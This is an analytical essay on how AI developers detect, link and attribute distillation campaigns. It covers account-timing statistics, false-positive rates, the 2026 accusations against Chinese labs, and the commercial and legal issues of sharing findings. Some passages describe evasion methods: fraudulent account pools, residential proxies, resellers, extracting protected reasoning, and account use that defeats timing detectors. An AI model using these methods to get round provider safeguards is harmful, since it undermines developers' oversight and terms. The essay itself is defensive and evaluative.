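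A developer can also link accounts without reading any requests or answers, by comparing when each request starts and when its answer finishes. These times form a pattern because a distiller's software chooses which account sends each request. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy sends a request through one account, waits for the answer, then moves to another account. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one falls idle another soon becomes active, which would not happen with 40 unrelated customers.

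Khilar's timing study measures the effect with the ratio

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests account i has in progress and N is the total for the group. For unrelated accounts the fluctuations add up and R is about 1. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, R is about 0.2, because the total hardly changes while the individual accounts switch on and off.

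The method works best when the developer already knows some of the campaign's accounts, for instance from a content classifier. Khilar gave it 20% of a campaign's accounts and used it to rank all the others. When the campaign's software chose accounts at random, the method ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92% to 95% of the time, after 20 minutes of traffic from 742 accounts. When the software kept each account for a minute before switching, it did so 64% to 74% of the time. If every copy of the software stays on its own account, the timing is identical to that of several honest customers, and no test based on timing can work.

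These timestamps are metadata, so the method could cover customers with ZDR, but it can't show what the accounts are doing. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own accounts, and the method identified those accounts perfectly.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Distillers are rare among a developer's customers, so even a good detector is unreliable for accusing individual accounts. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are harvesting answers for distillation, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest accounts, so only 8.7% of the flagged accounts would be distillers. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, distillers would still make up just under half of those flagged.

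Evidence that links accounts can improve this greatly. Suppose the developer has already confirmed a few distillers and tests whether each flagged account shares software with one of them. The test finds a link for 60% of the distillers and 0.5% of the honest accounts. If the test's errors are independent of the detector's, 570 distillers and about 50 honest accounts remain.

But the content detector and the link test may well wrongly flag the same accounts. An honest company that sends one template through twenty accounts is more likely than most to trigger the detector and to appear linked to something. If the link test finds a link for 20% of the honest accounts that were flagged, almost 2,000 of them stay on the list, and most of the accounts on it are again honest.

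| Invented example | Distillers | Honest accounts | Guilty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Flagged and linked, unrelated errors | 570 | 50 | 92% |
| Flagged and linked, related errors | 570 | 1,998 | 22% |

Different detectors may wrongly flag the same honest customers, because those who most resemble distillers do so in several ways at once. The clearest case is evaluators, who send a model hundreds of standard test questions to measure its ability, often from several accounts. In Khilar's October study, evaluators who worked through a mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts set off one of the detectors in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillers did. If the two groups send the same questions, a detector can't distinguish them by the text of their requests.

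Firms that process data in bulk can also be mistaken for distillers, as can companies that switch accounts when one reaches its limit, and teachers or auditors who ask for every step of an argument. Khilar simulated a test that slows some accounts in a group at random times and checks whether the work moves to others. The test flagged distillers who moved their work in every run, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup system in 82% to 98% of runs.

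The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the developer does next. A flag that only prompts a closer look does little harm, but a ban can stop a customer's product from working. A blocked request can also cost the customer money. 许 reports that since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, including the few they block by mistake. Liu and colleagues recommend that a person review each case before the developer acts, and that customers have a clear way to appeal.

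### What stored content adds

A developer can do much of this detection without keeping the text of requests. Classifiers work on live traffic, counters can record flags and volumes, and timing analysis needs only metadata. Anthropic's classifiers have led to bans on tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began distilling. Even the June detector could run on stored vectors rather than text. Storing content is therefore justified only if it allows something these methods can't do.

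The main advantage of retaining the content of API traffic is that the developer can search past traffic for a pattern it has only just discovered. Suppose an analyst learns on 20 November that a distiller adds a particular sentence to every prompt. A new classifier will find the sentence from then on, but a counter that wasn't set up to track it has no record of earlier uses. With 30 days of content, the analyst can find every account that has used the sentence since 21 October, including accounts that are no longer active. A developer could instead store a short code computed from each prompt, but an ordinary code of this kind changes completely if the distiller alters one word.

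Anthropic's September report describes such a search, though for biological research rather than distillation. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In another biological case, a platform sent researchers' requests through a service with ZDR to hide their content, and a distiller could do the same.

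Reviewers can also use the content of requests to check flags. A detector may flag an account only for sending a suspicious volume of similar text, while a person can quickly see that its fifty thousand requests contain invoices from one firm's suppliers. But at ten minutes per account, the 10,940 flagged accounts in the invented example would take one person over 1,800 hours to review, or about a year of work. Reviewers are more useful once other evidence has shortened the list, though evaluators may still be hard to clear.

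Finally, the text is evidence. If a banned customer appeals, or a developer wants to accuse a company publicly, a classifier score of 0.97 will convince few people, but prompts asking Claude to rewrite its hidden reasoning might. However, the text may not be kept long enough to be used. Alibaba's campaign ran from May to July 2026, and if Anthropic's systems had flagged nothing until the end of July, the text from May and most of June would already have passed the 30-day limit.

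## How accounts are linked and campaigns traced to companies

After a detector raises an alarm, analysts have to work out which accounts belong to the same campaign before they can try to attribute it to an organisation. Attribution is the harder step because the accounts often belong to a reseller who opened them under invented names.

### Joining accounts into one campaign

Suppose six accounts, A to F, look suspicious. A and B pay with the same card. B and C connect from the same server on the same evening. C, D, E and F send prompts built on one template, with the same spelling mistake, and D, E and F stop at the same minute and start again together forty minutes later. No single clue links all six, but the clues overlap, so an analyst can connect A to F through the accounts between them.

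Long chains of this kind are fragile. If each of ten links has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Analysts prefer to link accounts that share several clues, and some clues are much stronger than others. A shared payment card is strong evidence because strangers rarely share one. A shared IP address or template is weaker, since a whole university may use the same address and thousands of people may copy the same template from a tutorial. Synchronised timing shows that one program probably controls the accounts, but many honest companies also run their accounts this way.

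When Anthropic made its case against DeepSeek in February 2026, it reported identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It took these as signs of load balancing, which here means spreading requests over many accounts to get more answers, keep working if one account fails, and avoid detection.

Distillers can remove many of these links. Operators whom Anthropic later tied to Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. They also used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that each account seems to belong to a different household. But their software added the same instruction to every request, which could have linked the accounts if Anthropic could compare the text.

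Some links lead to the wrong people because resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and the account details attached to a stolen key are the victim's.

Even when every link is correct, linking accounts shows only that the same party runs them. In one case, a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with its other customers' requests. An analyst who correctly linked all of those accounts would have identified only the reseller running the network, because the shared cards and servers would be the reseller's. To name the company behind the distillation, a developer needs a clue that passes through the reseller unchanged, or information from another source.

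### The three accusations of February 2026

Anthropic said on 23 February that it had attributed three campaigns "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not say which cases the partners had confirmed.

| Company | Exchanges | Metadata disclosed | Content disclosed | Outside information |
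|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payments, coordinated timing, details that led to named researchers | Requests for reasoning, marking of answers, politically safe rewordings | None specified |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Details that matched senior staff | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Public profiles of the staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Unspecified request metadata and infrastructure | Coding and tool use | Public product roadmap |

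DeepSeek was the best known of the three companies, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers at the lab, and it didn't say which metadata it used. It might have been an email address, or a label that the lab's own software attached to each request. A label would be better evidence because it could remain in requests sent through a reseller.

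Someone else could have forged a label or an address, though it is hard to see who would gain by doing so over 150,000 requests. A more serious weakness is that an employee's account does not prove that the employer ordered the work. A few researchers could send 150,000 requests for their own project. This is much less plausible for Moonshot, where the metadata matched senior staff and the campaign involved millions of exchanges over several routes.

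The content of DeepSeek's requests also helped narrow down who could have sent them. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably training its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Such requests suggest a developer that has to satisfy Chinese censors, but many developers fit that description.

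In the MiniMax case, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic had noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained, so it did not have to search afterwards for a release that fit the traffic. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the dates matched, which Anthropic did not disclose. For example, if a company releases a model every three months, a campaign ending on a random date has a one-in-three chance of ending in the month before a release.

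Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A distiller would do this, but so would a reseller whose customers wanted the latest Claude. This detail is therefore weaker than the infrastructure evidence, which Anthropic mentioned but did not describe.

### What Google and OpenAI disclosed

In the same month, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. It called the campaign intellectual property theft but blamed companies and researchers in general, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google had evidently linked the prompts to one another, since it counted them as one campaign, but it did not publicly attribute them to anyone in particular.

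In a memo of 12 February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said it had seen such activity from accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. It was more cautious about other Chinese developers and university laboratories. It said they were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors, but not that they had used the answers for that purpose.

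Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, treated OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. The memo does provide some corroboration, since the two companies have separate logs and both linked accounts to DeepSeek staff within two weeks of each other. But Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, so the two accusations may rest partly on the same leads.

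OpenAI described a second case more fully on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026). It first saw activity in early July. The operators manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

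That is an average of four prompts per user over two days. No volume limit would have caught these users, and their payment details might have had nothing in common. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the pattern of their requests linked them, which is evidence from the content of their prompts.

OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. The 15,000 users are therefore an upper limit on the number linked to Moonshot, and OpenAI gave no figure for the cluster. Johnson noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons".

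Earlier that month, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of extracting reasoning by a very similar method between May and July. This makes OpenAI's attribution more believable. But the method alone doesn't identify Moonshot, because Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using it too, and outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August.

### The larger campaigns of summer 2026

In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. It said operators affiliated with the company had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September it raised the figure to more than 151 million for May to July and attributed further campaigns to other companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi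 and Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

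The periods differ so much in length that the totals are a poor measure of who distilled most intensively. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high.

The two Alibaba figures are also hard to reconcile. The June figure of 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days averages 640,000 a day. Even if all of those exchanges fell within the period covered by the later figure, at least 122 million would remain for the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the operators more than tripled their rate after Anthropic discovered them, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba some traffic that it had missed or not yet traced in June, or both. A developer's count depends on how much traffic it has traced as well as how much the distiller has sent.

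Distillers also share accounts, which makes campaigns harder to trace. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the Alibaba traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts had also been relaying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning each account to one company would have attributed some of those rivals' requests to Alibaba, so Anthropic had to sort requests individually. It has not published its sorting method or an error rate.

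The content of the prompts probably helped Anthropic trace the campaign to Moonshot. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi models. These customers believed they were talking to Kimi, and their prompts could easily show it. But a dishonest app that advertised Kimi and secretly used Claude would send Anthropic much the same prompts without Moonshot's involvement. To rule this out, Anthropic would need evidence about Moonshot's own systems. Anthropic says that Moonshot had built software to extract Claude's reasoning from the saved exchanges, but it doesn't say how it knows this.

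Anthropic reports that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, then passed some of those users' requests to Claude. The check would have happened on DeepSeek's servers, before anything reached Anthropic, so this case also raises the question of how Anthropic knew about it. Perhaps DeepSeek's engineers showed Claude the code for this check while asking for help with it. This is plausible, since Alibaba and Zhipu both used Claude to develop their training systems.

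Xiaomi replayed conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models through Claude, and most of the traffic began just as a free trial of one of those models was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to collect conversations for this purpose. Companies offer free trials for many other reasons, so the timing is much weaker evidence of Xiaomi's involvement than the replayed conversations are.

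A company can also obtain Claude's answers without sending any requests. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Those users may have had no connection with SenseTime, so even a complete log of their requests would not reveal the buyer. Anthropic probably learned of the purchase because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software.

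### The US government's accusations and China's replies

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling US models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

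In July, Kratsios made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. A developer can add a teacher model's answers late in training, so the dates do not refute him, even though five weeks is short for training a large model from scratch.

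China's Ministry of Commerce replied that Chinese companies had not distilled from US models and that distillation was widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3. The ministry's second point has some force, because US developers also distil models and call the technique legitimate. But it doesn't address the charge of using false accounts to get round a developer's restrictions, and the ministry would have had little need to make it if its denial were true. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's June letter.

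The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

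The agencies described several access routes:

- The companies used developers' own APIs and cloud providers.
- They used aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one service and automatically obscure details about the user.
- They bought from proxy resellers known as "transfer stations".
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

If a developer blocked one route, their software could switch to another automatically.

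Five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's September report. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report. The two lists may share sources, which would make the overlap weaker confirmation. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing indicators with the authorities, and the White House said in April that it would share information with US companies.

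The agencies listed models and skills to support their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, but gave no example prompts, network addresses or account records. A reader cannot tell which claims came from companies' logs and which from intelligence.

Some of the details are also wrong or at least confused. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. But they list GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, among the models it copied. DeepSeek also released the original R1 in January 2025, early in that period. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong.

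The list for Moonshot also oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run on their own computer. OpenAI's logs wouldn't show someone distilling a downloaded copy, so if the entry is correct, the evidence probably came from outside OpenAI, perhaps from an intelligence source or a company that hosts the model. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any particular model, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

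The agencies recommended three immediate actions for US companies: detecting suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training; and comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. For detection, they suggested watching for heavy use relative to the subscription price, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts that work at the pace of a large business.

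These three warning signs all come from metadata, so a developer could watch for them under ZDR. None of the three actions includes an instruction to store prompts for a set period, so they don't directly support a 30-day rule.

### How resellers and cloud platforms divide the evidence

Suppose a lab in Beijing pays a transfer station for access to Claude. The station forwards the lab's prompts through accounts it opened with false identities. It sends a third of the prompts directly to Anthropic's API, a third through a cloud platform and a third through an aggregator. The answers return by the same routes, and the lab receives them as if they had come from one service.

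| Holder | What it can record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer station | The lab's payments, prompts and answers | The lab's dealings with other resellers |
| Aggregator | The station's account and its requests to several developers | The lab behind the station |
| Cloud platform | The station's cloud account, network data and, if retention is on, content | Its requests on other platforms |
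| Anthropic | The accounts and content on its own API | The lab's payment, and some or all of the cloud traffic |

Each holder except the station has only some of the prompts. Khilar's rule is that the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of queries, so a holder that sees one third of the prompts has a signal only 58% as strong as it would have from all of them. It may also miss the one request that accidentally included a researcher's name.

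The station has the best evidence because it knows who paid, but it has little reason to give that evidence to Anthropic, whose rules it exists to evade. Anthropic reports that proxy operators often save exchanges without their users' knowledge and sell them to AI labs. The log that would help most with attribution may therefore be sold as training data.

A lab can also run the reseller itself. Anthropic says that MiniMax did so through a shell company that doesn't disclose its owner and sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic treats the lack of Chinese models, including MiniMax's own, as evidence that MiniMax set up the service to harvest exchanges. But an ordinary reseller might sell the same selection, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and would need a reseller only for American ones. Who owns the company matters more than what it sells,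 and Anthropic has not explained how it identified the owner.

Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. This makes sense when banned accounts are easy to replace, and Just Security reports that new ones took over within hours. Leaving accounts open during an investigation would give Anthropic more evidence about the distiller, but it may also let the distiller collect more answers.

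### What an outsider can check

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published mostly its conclusions. The one prompt it included was an approximation. Readers can look up MiniMax's releases or confirm that Moonshot has senior staff with public profiles, but they cannot see the metadata that Anthropic compared with this public information.

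Anthropic's September report has more technical detail about other kinds of misuse. For an operation behind a group of dating apps, Anthropic published a network address, a server name and the names of the apps' software packages, which other companies can search for in their own records. It gave no such list for the distillation campaigns. Withholding these details can be reasonable, because a reseller that learns which address exposed it can change the address. But it leaves outsiders with less to examine in the distillation cases, where Anthropic is accusing its own competitors.

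Anthropic also has a political interest in the accusations. In its February post, it argued that they strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it had long supported. This interest is a reason for someone without a stake to examine the logs. It is no reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaigns, and OpenAI has accused two of the same companies based on its own observations.

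The claim that Moonshot secretly passed customers to Claude would be fairly easy to test by comparing records. A Kimi customer who had saved a conversation from the period could give it to an independent examiner, who would look for the same text in Anthropic's records. A match would show that the conversation had reached Claude, but the examiner would still have to confirm that the customer had bought access from Moonshot itself and not from an app that only claimed to offer Kimi. The test would work only if Anthropic still had the text. It might still have conversations it had flagged as distillation, which are exempt from the 30-day retention limit.

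## What the logs tell a developer about rival firms, and who else is told

An analyst who traces a distillation campaign to a competitor often learns more than the competitor's identity, because the prompts are instructions for work on an unfinished product. They can reveal which skills the rival wants to improve, how it trains its models, when it may release a new model and who is working on it.

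### What a rival's requests give away

The subjects of the prompts are the most direct clue to what a rival wants to improve. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, StepFun used Claude and GPT models to make its Step 4 model better at coding and at using tools to carry out tasks. The agencies say Alibaba wanted help with customer-service dialogue, image creation and software engineering, and DeepSeek wanted help with legal work and creative writing. The agencies may have learned some of this from intelligence sources, but a developer could draw up a similar list by sorting its stored prompts by subject.

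A developer can also learn from the prompts how a rival trains its models. According to CNAS, distillers collect the teacher model's answers, use it as a grader, and ask it to clean their data. A data-cleaning request contains a piece of the rival's training set.

Grading can reveal the most because it continues throughout training. Suppose a lab asks Claude every Monday to grade its student model's attempts at 1,000 coding problems. Claude passes 310 of them in the first week, 450 in the third and 620 in the sixth. Such a score would typically vary by about 15 problems by chance, so the improvement is real. Anyone with the log could chart the unreleased model's progress and, when the scores level off, guess that a release is near.

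Some requests may contain a rival's source code. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for its own software development. A coding assistant has to read the files it works on, so Anthropic probably received parts of MiniMax's code. MiniMax also tried to get Claude Code to treat itself as a MiniMax product, perhaps so that the saved answers would not mention Claude.

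Where metadata identifies individual researchers, as Anthropic says it did for DeepSeek, the developer can also learn what each of them works on.

However, one developer's logs give a skewed picture of a rival's plans. Anthropic found that all three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart, such as coding and tool use. A lab that gets coding examples from Claude may get mathematics examples from Gemini, and Anthropic would then see only the lab's interest in coding. A developer also can't tell which answers the rival used for training.

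Developers can also easily mistake similar traffic from several rivals for coordination. CNAS notes that the three campaigns used similar methods and suggests that the companies may have coordinated. But it also describes two open-source programs, One-API and New-API, that resellers widely use to spread requests over many accounts. Labs that bought access from such resellers could leave similar patterns without any contact with one another.

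### MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model

When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not name that model or the one MiniMax was training.

Anthropic could have seen the switch just by counting requests per model. The count alone suggests that MiniMax was still collecting data and that its software could easily change teacher models. To switch so quickly, MiniMax needed only to read a public announcement and change one setting. CNAS takes the speed as a sign that Chinese companies continuously monitor US releases, which may be true but isn't needed to explain it.

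It is harder to explain why the other half of the traffic stayed where it was. MiniMax may have been comparing the two models or finishing a dataset with the older one, or some of its resellers may not yet have offered the new one. The content of the prompts could help to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic has published no breakdown, but an invented lab that sends 200,000 requests a day shows what one might reveal:

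| Task | Requests per day | Moved to the new model | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 80,000 | 64,000 | 80% |
| Using tools | 60,000 | 27,000 | 45% |
| Grading answers | 60,000 | 3,000 | 5% |
| Total | 200,000 | 94,000 | 47% |

From metadata alone, an analyst could get only the bottom row. With the content, the analyst could also see that the lab wanted the new model mainly for coding. The lab probably kept using the old model for grading so that this week's scores could be compared with last week's.

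Such knowledge is commercially valuable. Before MiniMax launched its model, Anthropic knew that the model was coming and which skills MiniMax was trying to give it. Anthropic wrote that the case had given it "unprecedented visibility into the life cycle of distillation attacks", from data generation to launch. A product team could use the same information to bring forward its own release, or to cut the price of its coding product just before the rival's came out. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did either.

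### When the rival is an open customer

Some rivals buy access under their own names, as OpenAI did until Anthropic withdrew its access to Claude in the summer of 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic acted after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code while they prepared GPT-5. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". He was referring to the ban on using Claude to "build a competing product or service", which covers more than training a competing model.

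OpenAI replied that it had been evaluating Claude, which it called standard industry practice for measuring progress and improving safety. It said it was disappointed by the decision because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes the original Wired report, which said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at coding and writing, and to see how it handled safety-related prompts.

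Both statements may be true, because Nulty was talking about staff who used a coding tool and OpenAI was talking about tests of a competitor's model. Neither company said that OpenAI had trained a model on Claude's answers, so the dispute was about building a competing product, not about distillation.

Anthropic said OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* noted that Anthropic did not clarify how the ban would affect such work. Evaluation is difficult to separate from product development. If OpenAI finds that Claude writes better code and then adjusts GPT-5, the evaluation has helped it build a competing product. Read literally, the clause would bar most benchmarking by rivals. In practice, Anthropic decides which of a competitor's uses to allow, and it can base that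 decision partly on the logs.

### Why evaluation, product use and training look alike

A rival lab that sends Claude 5,000 coding problems might score the answers and delete them, pass them to its programmers through an internal tool, or save them to train a model. The log would be the same in all three cases. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on adversarial distillation acknowledges that people also use every method it describes, including grading and synthetic data generation, for benign purposes. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

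Patterns over time can help, but each has exceptions:

| Purpose | Typical pattern | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The same questions for each new model, then silence | The lab can save the answers and train on them later |
| Product use | Long, irregular conversations during working hours | Automated tools run all night in large batches |
| Training | Many fresh questions about a few skills | Evaluators also write fresh questions, to avoid ones a model has already seen |

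A developer also can't tell distillation from evaluation by volume alone. An evaluator that asks each of six models 5,000 questions, five times each, sends 150,000 requests, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. MiniMax switched to a new model on the day it came out, but evaluators have good reason to do that too.

A developer can ask a customer that uses its real name what it is doing with the API, and write the answer into a contract. It can't do this with an account under a false name, so it has to rely more heavily on the logs to guess the account's purpose.

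### Limits on how developers use what they learn

When Anthropic introduced the June 2026 rule for its strongest models, it promised to use records only for safety. That promise may not cover the ordinary logs in which it found the February campaigns. Where it does apply, investigators may read a suspected distiller's prompts, but Anthropic should not use those prompts to plan a product launch.

Anthropic can limit who opens a record, but it cannot control what a reviewer remembers. The limits also have little effect once a finding is published. Anthropic's own product staff, like anyone else, could read in its February post that Moonshot was working on agents that operate a computer.

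Confidentiality clauses also give customers some protection, since they usually restrict what a supplier may do with their information. OpenAI was openly a customer and could have invoked such a clause, but MiniMax would first have had to admit that the fraudulent accounts were its own.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Some customers can see who has opened their data, but not how that person used it. An auditor could test whether the access controls work, but would also need records of how the company made its decisions to find out whether knowledge of a rival had influenced a launch date or a price. As far as public documents show, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given any outsider the means to check for that influence.

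### Who receives the findings

Other developers receive some of the findings through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The announcement doesn't mention distillation, but the threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access, which would cover fraudulent accounts. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information and that the Forum planned a trial with non-member companies.

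In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The cooperation was apparently narrower than the headline suggests. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The two accounts are compatible if members share signs of distillation but each decides alone what to do about them.

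Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud companies. Cloud companies share information less freely in return, because companies such as AWS promise customers not to pass their prompts to the models' developers. Some cloud companies also compete with Anthropic. Google, for example, develops Gemini and holds the records for one version of Claude.

The companies have made their accusations directly to Congress. OpenAI addressed its February memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish distillers.

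Security agencies receive findings too. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic says it investigates misuse, bans the accounts and, "when relevant", shares what it has learned with governments and other partners. The agencies' September advisory then gave the public a fairly detailed account of what several companies were working on.

CNAS also recommends that the NSA tell US developers which organisations are behind anonymous accounts and how resellers' networks operate. This would help with attribution, but it would also give private companies state intelligence about their competitors. CNAS says existing oversight should keep intelligence and commercial activity apart.

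In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) also favoured sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, because both measures also help against threats other than distillation. She warned that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from governments and the public.

### Technical indicators or the prompts themselves

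The companies have publicly described sharing only technical indicators of distillation, which could include network addresses, payment details and when accounts were active. They may share more about other kinds of misuse. The Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which consist largely of prompts, although researchers may have written many of them.

The US Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' communications. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but CNAS considers it unsettled whether this would cover sharing across the industry. CNAS therefore proposes that companies share metadata and hashes of prompts in a common database. Technology companies already use such a database to find copies of terrorist material. If Anthropic and Google both added the same hash, each would know that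 the other had seen the same prompt, though neither had shared the text.

Companies could allow for small changes in wording by hashing short runs of words instead of the whole prompt. A 40-word template contains 36 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so 31 of the 36 hashes, or 86%, would still match. But five words are much easier to guess than forty. A company could hash a phrase it suspected customers had used and look for the result in the database, so hashing short runs hides less of what customers wrote.

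### The competition-law objection

Competition law discourages rivals from exchanging sensitive commercial information or agreeing whom to serve. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a payment card opened forty fraudulent accounts, OpenAI can look for the card in its own records. If Anthropic adds that the card's owner is training a coding model for release in November, it is sharing market intelligence about a common competitor that OpenAI doesn't need to find the accounts. A joint decision to refuse a customer could be legally riskier still. It could also do more harm, because an honest evaluator that one company had flagged by mistake might lose access to every leading model.

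The usual reply is that companies can share technical signs of an attack without discussing prices or plans. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote similar protection into law the following year. CNAS wants the two agencies to issue equivalent guidance for distillation. Meserole also asked for guidance in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), writing that clarity on distillation "would be especially valuable".

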